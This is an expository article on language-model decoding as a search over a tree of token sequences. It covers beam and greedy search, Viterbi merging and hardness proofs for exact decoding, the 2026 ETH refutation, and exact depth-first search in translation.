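# Why language-model decoding is a tree-search problem

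## The tree of token sequences and the likelihood being maximised

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word, and the tokens available to a model make up its vocabulary. A second procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to produce an output. In translation and summarisation, decoding has traditionally been a search for the output to which the model gives the highest probability. The candidate outputs form a tree, because those that begin with the same tokens share the start of their path, so this search is an optimisation problem on a tree. Researchers have used proofs, exact and approximate searches, and sampling experiments to study how hard the problem is and whether its solution is worth finding.

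The model works one token at a time. Given an input x, say a French sentence or a news article, it returns a probability for each possible first token. The decoder picks one, appends it and runs the model again, which gives the probabilities of the second token, and so on until a special end token closes the output. The chain rule of probability then supplies the probability of the whole output y_1 … y_n:

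P(y_1 … y_n | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1})

The joint likelihood of an output is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The chain rule is exact, so a model that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every text it could write.

### From tokens to a tree

In *Uncertainty-Guided Optimization on Large Language Model Search Trees*, Grosse, Wu and colleagues (2024) place the input at the root of the tree. Each edge adds one token and carries that token's probability. A path ends in a leaf when it reaches the end token or a fixed maximum depth d, counted in tokens from the root. Every node is therefore a prefix, the beginning of one or more outputs. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), the sentence "cats are playful." is a path of four edges, the last of which adds the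 full stop. It shares its first edge with every other output that starts with "cats".

The structure is a tree rather than a smaller network because a modern model bases each probability on the whole prefix, which older models did not do. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) used a bigram language model in its translation experiments, in which the probability of a word depends only on the word before it. When such a model is used by itself, any continuation has the same probability after all prefixes of the same length that end in the same word, so a program can keep only the most probable of those prefixes. With 32,000 words and 20 steps, that takes about twenty billion elementary operations, which a computer can do easily. When the whole prefix matters, the same continuation may have quite different probabilities after two prefixes that differ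 only in their first token, so the program can no longer safely discard the less probable prefix.

With a vocabulary of b tokens and a depth of d there are b^d paths. The figure is slightly too high, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, because nothing follows an end token. An exact count is easy enough. Of the b tokens, b − 1 are ordinary ones, so there are (b − 1)^k outputs with exactly k ordinary tokens. The number k can be anything from 0, where the end token comes first and the output is empty, to d, where the output runs into the depth limit. The total is

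(b − 1)^0 + (b − 1)^1 + … + (b − 1)^d

For realistic vocabularies the correction hardly matters. At b = 32,000 and d = 20 the exact sum is about 0.06% smaller than b^d.

Those two numbers describe a modest case. The 32,000 is the vocabulary of Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, according to a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). Twenty tokens is about one sentence: token and sentence counts in *TRACE* (2026) work out at between 15 and 28 tokens per sentence for the reasoning text of all but one of the models it covers. The logarithm of 32,000 to base 10 is about 4.505, and twenty times that is 90.1, so

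32,000^20 ≈ 1.3 × 10^90

Vocabularies have grown since. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 128,000 tokens for its model, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) gives 248,044 for Qwen 3.6, which would raise the count for twenty tokens to about 8 × 10^107. A larger vocabulary also tends to encode the same text in fewer tokens, which offsets some of the increase. Length affects the count far more because it is the exponent. Grosse and colleagues generate summaries of 40 tokens, which gives 1.6 × 10^180 paths with Llama 2's vocabulary. Current models write much longer reasoning traces before they answer. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a benchmark of mostly unsolved mathematical problems and recorded averages of roughly 55,000 to 64,000 output tokens per problem, depending on the difficulty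 level. Even at 55,000 tokens, the number of possible paths has about 280,000 digits.

There are too many paths to list, but nearly all of them are gibberish with almost no probability, so the count is a poor guide to how many a sensible search would have to examine. The bigram case shows that a search can be easy even when the number of paths is huge, so proving that the search is hard requires an argument about the model itself.

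### The objective and the value of a node

The traditional objective is to find the complete output with the highest joint likelihood, the most likely sequence or mode. In practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

log P(y_1 … y_n | x) = log P(y_1 | x) + log P(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log P(y_n | x, y_1 … y_{n−1})

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the same sequence maximises both the product of the probabilities and the sum of their logarithms. Using the sum avoids numerical underflow. A product of 130 factors of 0.5 is below the normal range of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas the sum of their natural logarithms is about −90.

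A toy tree illustrates the objective. Its vocabulary is A, B and the end token, and its outputs are at most two tokens long.

- At the root, A has probability 0.5, B has 0.4 and the end token 0.1.
- After A, the probabilities are 0.4 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for the end token.
- After B, they are 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.9 for the end token.

The formula above gives 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 outputs (b^d would give 9), and their likelihoods sum to one.

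| Output | Product | Joint likelihood | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, end | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| A, A | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| A, B | 0.5 × 0.35 | 0.175 | −1.74 |
| A, end | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| end (the empty output) | 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| B, A | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| B, B | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

The most likely sequence is B followed by the end token, although A is the more probable first token. A's probability is split roughly equally among three continuations, so each of the resulting sequences has a low probability. After B the model is almost certain to stop, so B followed by the end token keeps nearly all of B's probability of 0.4.

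Grosse and colleagues describe the same thing with an optimal value for every node, meaning the joint likelihood of the best complete output that passes through it. The definition is recursive:

- v(leaf) = the joint likelihood of the output that ends there
- v(any other node) = the largest v among its children

In the toy tree, v(A) is 0.20, the largest of 0.20, 0.175 and 0.125. Similarly, v(B) is 0.36, and the end token at the root is a leaf with value 0.10. The root's value is the largest of these three, 0.36, which is the likelihood of the best output in the tree. Anyone who knew the values could go directly to that output by moving to the highest-valued child at each step.

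A node's value depends on the leaves below it, but the search starts at the root. Grosse and colleagues factor this value into the likelihood of the prefix so far and the likelihood of the best possible continuation. The first factor is known when the search reaches the node. The second is 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, but the probabilities at the root don't include it, so the search has to explore below each node to find it.

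Searching even a few levels down the tree takes a lot of computation. *Investigating the Decoders of Maximum Likelihood Sequence Models* (2020) describes a decoder that looks k steps ahead before it commits to a token, so it searches a subtree with about b^k leaves. With two steps and 32,000 tokens, that is about a billion leaves. Running the model once on a prefix, called a node expansion, gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so covering the billion leaves takes only about 32,000 expansions. But the decoder would need all of those expansions to choose a single token, and they would not determine the node's value unless the output ended within two steps.

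Extending a prefix can never raise its likelihood, because no probability exceeds 1. Once a search has found a complete output, it can therefore discard every prefix whose likelihood is no higher, along with the subtree below it. The look-ahead decoder prunes subtrees this way. How much this pruning helps depends on the tree. In the toy example, a search that has already found B, at 0.36, must still explore A, because A has a likelihood of 0.5 and could lead to a more likely output than B.

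### Why translation and summarisation took up this objective

The original argument for choosing the most likely sequence was that it minimises the chance of error. Brown and colleagues gave every pair of sentences a probability, meaning the chance that a translator given one would produce the other, and translated a sentence by looking for its most probable counterpart. Three years later, in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown et al. made the argument easier to accept. They imagined that a French speaker first thinks of an English sentence and translates it mentally, so the system's job is to recover that English sentence. On this view there is one right answer, and a nearly correct translation counts as an error just as much as nonsense does.

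Decision theory gives a short argument for choosing the most likely sequence. Let the utility of choosing output h be 1 if h is exactly the right output y, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of h is the sum over all y of P(y | x) times that utility. Every term is zero except the one where y equals h, so the expected utility is P(h | x). The most likely sequence therefore has the best chance of an exact match. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, treat this as the justification of the traditional rule, known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. They add that the name is a historical accident. Brown and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to combine a prior probability for the sentence with a translation probability, while a neural translation model computes P(y | x) directly and has no prior.

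The same is true of summarisation. The system takes an article and must produce a single summary, so it needs some rule for choosing one.

The derivation is sound, so any weakness must lie in its assumptions, most obviously the requirement of an exact match. Eikema and Aziz call this a questionable criterion for translation because it gives no credit for a paraphrase. Brown and colleagues themselves acknowledged that a sentence usually has many acceptable translations and that the choice among them is largely a matter of taste. In one experiment, they took 38 English sentences of fewer than 11 words, shuffled the words of each, and looked for the order to which a language model gave the highest probability. This was the original order in 24 cases. In 8 more, the order differed but the meaning was the same, as when "Now let me mention some of the disadvantages" came back with "now" at the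 end. The success rate is 63% if only exact matches count, and 84% if sentences with the same meaning count too.

The toy tree has the same flaw. Suppose its three outputs beginning with A are different wordings of one translation. Together they have half the probability, more than all the outputs beginning with B combined, but the exact-match criterion picks an output beginning with B because A's half is split three ways. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, the main alternative, replaces exact match with a graded measure of similarity and picks the output that is on average most similar to what the model might have produced. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) treats MAP decoding as the special case in which only identical texts count as similar.

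For texts of any substantial length, even the likeliest sequence may well have almost no chance of occurring. When Grosse and colleagues had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write 40-token summaries using a beam search of width 5 (explained below), the outputs had an average log-likelihood of −21.33, which corresponds to a probability of about one in two billion. The likeliest of all possible summaries would have a higher probability than this.

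*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* distinguishes the distribution of texts people would write from the distribution the model has learned. The most likely sequence under the human distribution has the best chance of matching a human text, but the model's most likely sequence has that property only as far as the model is accurate, and a model can be badly wrong about particular texts. In the remaining 6 of Brown and colleagues' 38 cases, the highest-scoring order was garbage, as when "In our organization research has two missions" became a sentence about a "missions research organization". When a model gives a worse output a higher likelihood than a better one, that is a model error, and better search cannot fix it. A much-studied example in neural models is the empty output, which can have a higher likelihood than any sensible text.

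The exact-match argument does not apply to open-ended writing, because a story or a conversation has no particular text that the system should produce. For these tasks, decoders usually sample, drawing each token at random with the probabilities the model gives. On the toy tree, this would return B in 36% of runs, AA in 20%, and an empty output in 10%. Practical systems often restrict the draw to the few most probable tokens to avoid improbable ones. Xiao and Zhu report that sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text, because it gives more varied outputs. Still, as recently as July 2026, *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) listed MAP decoding, the older approach, among the most popular strategies for text generation, while noting that a high probability does not guarantee quality.

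### Greedy decoding and beam search

A system that cannot search the whole tree for the most likely sequence must use an approximation. The one that needs the least computation is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.

1. Run the model on the input and pick the token with the highest probability.
2. Append it and run the model on the longer prefix.
3. Repeat until the end token comes up or the output reaches the maximum depth.

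On the toy tree, greedy decoding takes A at the root (0.5 against 0.4 and 0.1), then A again (0.4 against 0.35 and 0.25), and stops at the depth limit. It returns AA with a likelihood of 0.20, a little over half of what it could have reached through B. The prefix B was available at the first step, but greedy decoding never went back to it.

Greedy decoding can also go wrong after the first token. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with four tokens in which greedy decoding produces A, B, C and the end token, with a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Choosing C at the second step has a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, but it leads to a more likely continuation. The resulting sequence of A, C, B and the end token has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

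Beam search hedges. It keeps the w most likely prefixes at each depth, where w is the beam width, and discards the others.

1. Run the model on the input and keep the w most probable first tokens as prefixes.
2. Run the model on each prefix that is still open. This gives up to w × b extended prefixes.
3. Score every extension by its joint likelihood from the root, and keep the best w. A prefix that has reached the end token is complete; it competes for its place with its likelihood as it stands.
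4. Repeat until all the survivors are complete or at the maximum depth, and return the most likely of them.

With w = 2 on the toy tree, the first step keeps A (0.5) and B (0.4) and drops the empty output (0.1). The second step runs the model on both prefixes and keeps the two most probable of the six candidates, which are B followed by the end token (0.36) and AA (0.20). The search then ends and returns B, the best output in the tree. Greedy decoding, which is the case w = 1, misses B because it keeps only A after the first step.

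As for cost, Grosse and colleagues count node expansions, because running the model is by far the most expensive part of any such search. Greedy decoding to depth d takes d expansions. Beam search takes one at the root and w at each later depth, so if no prefix closes early the total is

1 + w × (d − 1)

On the toy tree, beam search makes 3 expansions and greedy decoding makes 2. Only 3 nodes in the tree have children, so beam search saves no expansions over a complete search here, but it does on larger trees. In the summarisation test, beam search of width 5 over 40 tokens needed 1 + 5 × 39 = 196 expansions, in a tree with well over 10^180 paths. The number of expansions grows in proportion to length and width, while the tree grows exponentially with length. Xiao and Zhu say that widths usually range from 2 to 5 and that the gains from a wider beam often diminish.

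Many working systems also adjust the score. Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1, so the plain objective favours short outputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* divides the summed log-probabilities by the output's length raised to a power, usually 0.75. The sum is negative, so dividing by a larger number moves it closer to zero, which reduces the penalty on long outputs. A decoder with this correction maximises the adjusted score rather than the joint likelihood, so it can correctly return an output that is less likely than one it passed over.

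Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most likely output at any width that leaves part of the tree unexplored. With a beam of width w, the prefix ranked w + 1 is discarded, and the result won't show whether it was the start of the most likely output. Brown and colleagues, whose own decoder also had to discard most candidates, called a failure to find the most likely sentence a search error. If a person's translation has a higher likelihood than the system's, the decoder has made such an error. They warned against reading too much into this, because a better search might "simply find an even more probable sentence that nonetheless is incorrect".

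## Proofs about finding the most likely sequence

A tree with b^d paths can be easy to search, as the bigram example showed. The difficulty of decoding depends on how much of the prefix affects the next token.

### Merging prefixes in a Markov model

In a Markov model, the next-token probabilities depend only on the current state, and the number of states is fixed. The state of a bigram model is the last token. The Viterbi algorithm is the standard way to find the best path through such a model, and it merges all prefixes that end in the same state.

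The toy tree becomes a Markov model if the probabilities after A hold after every prefix ending in A, and those after B hold after every prefix ending in B. Suppose the depth limit is now three tokens. After two tokens, the unfinished prefixes are AA (0.20), BA (0.02), AB (0.175) and BB (0.02). AA and BA both end in A, so any continuation multiplies their likelihoods by the same factor, and BA remains a tenth as likely as AA. The program can therefore drop BA without losing the best output. It can also drop BB, because AB ends in the same token and is more likely. The best three-token output is A, B and the end token, with a likelihood of 0.175 × 0.9 = 0.1575. The best output overall is still B followed by the end token, at 0.36.

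In general, let best(t, s) be the likelihood of the best prefix of t tokens that ends in state s. Then

best(t, s) = the largest value of best(t − 1, r) × P(s | r) over all states r

The program fills in these values one depth at a time, recording which r gave the best value in each comparison. It also stores the best finished output, and at the end it traces that sequence backwards. With b states, each depth takes about b² multiplications, so the whole search takes about d × b², which grows only in proportion to the length of the output. Viterbi cannot miss the best output because it keeps the best prefix for every state, whereas beam search may lose every prefix that ends in a particular token.

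A longer memory requires more computation. If the next token depends on the last two tokens, there are b² states and each depth takes about b³ multiplications, or 3 × 10^13 for a vocabulary of 32,000. If it depends on the whole prefix, merging no longer works. A bigram model gives "and fled" the same probability after "She sat near the bank" as after "She then robbed the bank", so a program can merge the two prefixes by keeping only the more likely one. A modern model might assign the first prefix four times the probability of the second, but make "and fled" two hundred times as likely after the second. The robbery sentence would then be fifty times as likely as the other, but a program that had merged the prefixes would have discarded it.

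A model that reads only the last k tokens is still a Markov model, but it has up to b^k states. If the output fits within those k tokens, every prefix is a separate state, so no prefixes can be merged.

### A reduction from Boolean satisfiability

The failure of Viterbi rules out only one algorithm. To show that a problem is hard for every algorithm, complexity theorists use a reduction, which is a proof that any fast algorithm for the problem would also give a fast algorithm for an older problem believed to be hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives a short reduction from Boolean satisfiability (SAT). An instance of SAT is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether any assignment of values makes the formula true.

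SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For SAT, the proof is an assignment. SAT is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Because SAT is both in NP and NP-hard, it is called NP-complete.

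Complexity theory describes how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, so Pachet and Roy treat the model as part of the input. They allow any model that has a compact description and whose next-token probabilities a computer can calculate in polynomial time. For a formula with m variables, they build a model with five tokens: 0, 1, b0, b1 and the end token.

1. In each of the first m steps, 0 and 1 have a probability of 1/2 each. Every prefix of m bits therefore has a likelihood of 1/2^m and stands for one assignment.
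2. At step m + 1, the model evaluates the formula on those bits. If the formula is true, the end token has a probability of 1.
3. If the formula is false, b0 and b1 have a probability of 1/2 each, and the end token follows with certainty.

Take the formula (v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v2), where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

| v1, v2 | v1 or v2 | not v1 or v2 | Outputs | Likelihood of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
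| 0, 0 | false | true | 00 b0 end, 00 b1 end | 1/8 |
| 0, 1 | true | true | 01 end | 1/4 |
| 1, 0 | true | false | 10 b0 end, 10 b1 end | 1/8 |
| 1, 1 | true | true | 11 end | 1/4 |

An exact decoder returns one of the satisfying assignments, 01 or 11, followed directly by the end token. If the formula also contained the clauses (v1 or not v2) and (not v1 or not v2), no assignment would satisfy it. The tree would then have eight outputs, each with a likelihood of 1/8, and the decoder would return one whose third token is b0 or b1. The token at position m + 1 therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. A fast exact decoder for all such models could solve SAT quickly, so exact decoding is NP-hard.

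The likelihoods in the upper part of this tree don't help a search choose between branches. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 prefixes of 100 bits, all equally likely, so a beam search of width 5 has to choose among them arbitrarily. Pruning doesn't help either, because when a search has found an output with a likelihood of 1/2^(m+1), every prefix of up to m bits is still at least twice as likely.

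A small change to the construction shows that even approximating the highest likelihood is hard. So far, the best and worst outputs differ only by a factor of two, so any output is within a factor of two of the best. Suppose the model instead produces r random bits after a failing assignment, rather than one. Each failing output then has a likelihood of 1/2^(m+r), and with r = 20, a decoder guaranteed to come within a factor of a million of the best likelihood would solve SAT.

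Pachet and Roy also state a yes-or-no version of the problem. Given a model, a length n and a threshold τ, is there a complete output of n tokens with a likelihood of at least τ? In the example, n is 3 and τ is 1/4. This version is NP-complete. It is in NP because anyone given a suitable output can check it by multiplying its n token probabilities and comparing the product with τ. The same multiplication, applied to an output found by beam search, gives a lower bound on the likelihood of the most likely sequence. For models in general, there is no known short proof that no other output is more likely.

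### Adding up completions

Some tasks require a sum over many outputs, such as writing a line of exactly twelve syllables or a passage that leads up to a fixed ending. To sample such texts with the correct relative probabilities, a decoder needs the total probability, for each candidate token, of the completions that meet the condition. Ordinary sampling does not require this calculation because, if the model always stops eventually, the probabilities of all completions of a prefix add up to 1. The decoder can therefore draw the next token without looking ahead.

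Pachet and Roy prove that the sum is hard to compute even when the only condition is that the output has a certain length. In the example above, the three-token outputs are 01 and 11, each followed by an end token, and their likelihoods add up to 1/2. Multiplying by 2^m = 4 gives 2, the number of satisfying assignments. The same calculation works for every formula, so a program that could compute the sum could also count satisfying assignments.

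That makes the sum #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Solving SAT only requires knowing whether the count is zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it is still unknown whether such counting problems can be solved in polynomial time. He was writing about Anthropic's proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which leaves this question open. Sampling from a power distribution, which raises the likelihood of every output to a power and rescales the results, also involves sums over completions.

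An approximate answer may be much easier to get. Half of all samples from the example model have three tokens, so a few hundred draws would give a good estimate of the sum. But if a formula has 100 variables and a single solution, the sum is 1/2^100, and sampling would in practice never produce an output of the right length. In a Markov model, a program can compute these sums exactly by using the Viterbi recurrence and adding the candidates for each state instead of taking the largest.

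### Recurrent networks and unlimited depth

Pachet and Roy's class of models is very broad, but Chen, Gilroy and colleagues had already proved hardness results for one specific kind of neural network, the recurrent network, in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017). A recurrent network keeps a fixed number of values, its hidden state, which it updates after each token and uses to calculate the next probabilities. The hidden state resembles the state of a Markov model, but in theory it has infinitely many possible settings, because each value can be a fraction with any number of digits. Even a single value can therefore encode the whole prefix.

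Chen and colleagues study one-layer networks that end in a softmax, the function that language models normally use to turn scores into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Every probability is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

If output length is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no program can determine for every such network whether any output has a likelihood above a given threshold. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this in every case. Chen and colleagues build a network with a single ordinary token that simulates one step of an arbitrary program for each token it reads. While the program is running, the end token becomes steadily less probable. If the program never stops, no output has a likelihood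 above 0.12. If it stops after T steps, the end token gradually becomes more probable, and an output of roughly 3T tokens has a likelihood of at least 0.25. Determining whether any output has a likelihood above 0.12 would therefore also determine whether the program stops.

In the case where the program never stops, all finite outputs together have a probability of only about 14%, and the rest belongs to text that goes on forever. Chen and colleagues call a network consistent if its finite outputs have a total probability of 1. For a consistent network, the threshold question is decidable by a simple procedure:

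1. List the finite outputs in any order and add up their likelihoods.
2. Answer "yes" as soon as one of them exceeds the threshold c.
3. Answer "no" as soon as the total exceeds 1 − c, because the outputs that remain have less than c between them.

With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the search can stop once it has accounted for more than 70% of the probability. But it is also undecidable whether a network is consistent, so there is no general way to check in advance that the procedure will finish.

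Even for consistent networks, the most likely output can be extremely long. Among simulated programs that eventually stop, the longest running time grows with program size faster than any function a computer can calculate. The most likely output of the corresponding network is even longer than that running time. So no computable formula can take the size of a consistent network and return a search depth guaranteed to include its most likely output.

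The depth limit d therefore makes the search finite, so a program could in principle go through all b^d paths. It would find the most likely output within the limit, which may not be the most likely overall. The undecidability result applies only to idealised networks, because a real computer stores each value with a fixed number of bits. A real network has finitely many states, though still far too many for Viterbi. A thousand 16-bit values allow 2^16,000 combinations.

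Limiting the length to a polynomial in the size of the network makes the problem NP-complete. Chen and colleagues prove this by starting from a problem with n binary variables and k linear constraints. The network produces n bits with nearly equal probabilities and then gives the end token a probability of (s + 1)/(k + 2), where s is the number of constraints that the bits satisfy. With three constraints, this probability ranges from 1/5 if the bits satisfy none to 4/5 if they satisfy all three. The end token has a tiny probability at every other step, so the most likely output is the bit string that satisfies the most constraints. The problem is also APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot get arbitrarily close to the best likelihood for all networks.

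### Several token sequences for the same text

So far each output has been a sequence of tokens, but users read text, and many token sequences can spell the same text. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell the same word. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count 52 ways to split this word and more than 10^267 ways to split the paper's abstract. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences. A text with two tokenisations of probability 0.15 each is therefore more likely than a text with a single tokenisation of probability 0.2, but a search for the most likely token sequence would pick the second text.

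Geh and colleagues prove that even when the text is known, finding its most likely tokenisation is NP-complete. Their proof again starts from a SAT formula and writes a string with "abc" for every variable and "d" for every clause. Splitting an "abc" into "a" and "bc" sets its variable to true, and splitting it into "ab" and "c" sets it to false. Their model gives a "d" a probability of 0.9 if the choices so far make its clause true, and a much lower probability otherwise. Some tokenisation reaches a high enough likelihood only if the formula has a solution. A similar construction shows that the total probability of a text is #P-hard to compute. For bigram models, merging makes it easy to find the best tokenisation.

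Geh and colleagues also tried the search on trained models. Their program started from the likelihood of the standard tokenisation, discarded every partial tokenisation whose likelihood fell below it, and stopped after at most an hour. The search time grew exponentially with the length of the string. On strings short enough to search in practice, the standard tokenisation was usually the most likely one. One exception is "tongueless" in Google's Gemma model, where the standard tokenisation has 47% of the word's probability and the split into "tongue" and "less" has 52%. The problem is NP-complete, but for most ordinary text the standard tokenisation seems to be the most likely.

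### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it does not prove that exponential time is necessary, since many running times lie between the two. To close this gap, researchers assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each clause joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". Pachet and Roy's reduction turns m variables into outputs of at most m + 2 tokens, so under ETH the worst-case time for exact decoding grows exponentially with depth.

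In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis. Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed limit on the length of the clauses, it counts the solutions of a formula in a time of

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

multiplied by a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH had ruled out. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input, in 14 million output tokens. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

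In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. The formula (v1 or v2) and (v2 or v3) has five solutions, but its clauses share v2, so a program can't count the solutions of each clause separately and multiply. The method gradually replaces v2 in the second clause with v3, using a parameter T that runs from 0 to 1. At T = 1 the second clause contains only v3, so the formula splits into independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the quantity being counted follows the line 5 − 2T. A program that knows the value and slope at T = 1 can work back to T = 0 and recover the original count of 5. For larger formulas the line becomes a polynomial curve, and most of the difficulty is in splitting the formula at enough values of T to reconstruct the curve.

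This does not give a faster decoder. Fortnow points out that the algorithm covers only SAT with clauses of limited length, not NP problems in general. It offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Decoding a neural network should run into the same obstacle, because a formula describing the network needs variables for the intermediate results of its calculations, and a large network has billions of them.

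The new algorithms would also begin to help only on inputs too large to exist physically. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's parameters that the faster of its two algorithms amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266. Anthropic's algorithm would begin to help at smaller sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves it so that it would overtake the best older methods at about 2^420 clauses, for formulas with as many clauses as variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new approach will never beat the method behind today's practical SAT solvers.

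However, the refutation removes the usual argument that exact decoding needs exponential time, and any replacement has to rest on another unproved hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose a return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. Because Pachet and Roy's outputs are barely longer than the number of variables, the hypothesis would still give a bound only slightly weaker than the old one, ruling out, for example, exact decoding in time 2^(d^0.99).

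Brunner and colleagues mention a stronger hypothesis, also still open, that no algorithm for formulas with clauses of unlimited length can do substantially better than trying all 2^n assignments. Pachet and Roy's reduction accepts clauses of any length, so if this hypothesis is true, some models have no exact decoder much faster than exhaustive search. ETH lasted 27 years before it was refuted, which is a reason not to rely too much on either of its possible successors.

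P versus NP remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect AI to settle it soon. If P equals NP, then exact decoding at polynomial length has a polynomial-time algorithm, although it might well be too slow to use.

### Worst cases and trained models

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm works for every model in a class. The proofs use models built by hand to encode a difficult problem, and a model trained on human text may be much easier to search.

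Pachet and Roy's construction uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which a softmax cannot produce. But satisfying outputs are twice as likely as failing ones, so the construction still works if sufficiently small probabilities replace the zeros. The constructions of Chen et al. and Geh et al. don't use zeros or ones.

More importantly, there is little reason to expect trained models to resemble these constructions. In Pachet and Roy's tree, all prefixes of a given length up to m are equally likely, and nothing distinguishes the good ones until the model has evaluated the formula. A translation model has learned to assign higher probability to some beginnings than to others, and a likely beginning often leads to a likely sentence.

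Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a requested metre by one syllable. That seems too strong, because ordinary sampling doesn't look ahead and so would sometimes miss the metre even if looking ahead were easy. Chen and colleagues claim more modestly that their results give some justification for greedy decoding and beam search. But the proofs don't show whether a given trained model needs such approximations, and the only way to find out is to run an exact search on it and count the node expansions.

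## Exact search in translation and grammar-correction models

Early attempts to measure search errors in neural translation could only compare outputs that beam search had found. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) had one translation model score the 50 best outputs of a stronger combination of models, then compared the output it rated most likely with the best one from its own list. On transcripts of telephone conversations, the stronger combination's list contained a more likely output in only 2.5% of cases. They concluded that existing search algorithms were sufficient, but beam search had produced both lists, so the comparison could not reveal outputs that beam search always misses.

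Two years later, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presented an exact search method and the first exact count of search errors in neural translation. Beam search missed the most likely sequence for more than half of the sentences tested.

### Depth-first search with a bound

The method relies on the fact that adding a token never raises a prefix's likelihood. Stahlberg and Byrne first run an ordinary beam search and take the likelihood of its output as a bound, g. The most likely sequence must be at least this likely. A recursive program then explores the tree from the root:

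1. Run the model on the current prefix, which gives the likelihood of every one-token extension. Look at the end token first.
2. If the end token gives a complete output more likely than g, store that output and raise g to its likelihood.
3. Cut every extension whose likelihood is below g, along with its whole subtree.
4. Move to each remaining extension in turn and repeat from step 1.

When no extensions remain, the stored output is the most likely sequence. The search is called depth-first because it follows one branch to the end before starting the next, so it needs to store little more than its current path.

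On the toy tree, beam search of width 2 has already found B followed by the end token, so the bound g starts at 0.36. Expanding the root gives A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and the empty output at 0.1, and the search cuts the empty output because it is below g. The three extensions of A have likelihoods of 0.20, 0.175 and 0.125, so the search cuts them too. Under B, the end token gives 0.36, which only matches g, and the other two extensions have likelihoods of 0.02 each. The search ends after expanding the root, A and B, having proved that no output has a likelihood above 0.36.

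The search saves nothing on a tree where only three nodes have children, because it expands all three. If outputs can be up to 20 tokens long and each token depends only on the one before it, as in the Markov version of the tree, 1,048,575 prefixes have children. The search still expands only three of them, because every unfinished two-token prefix already has a probability below 0.36.

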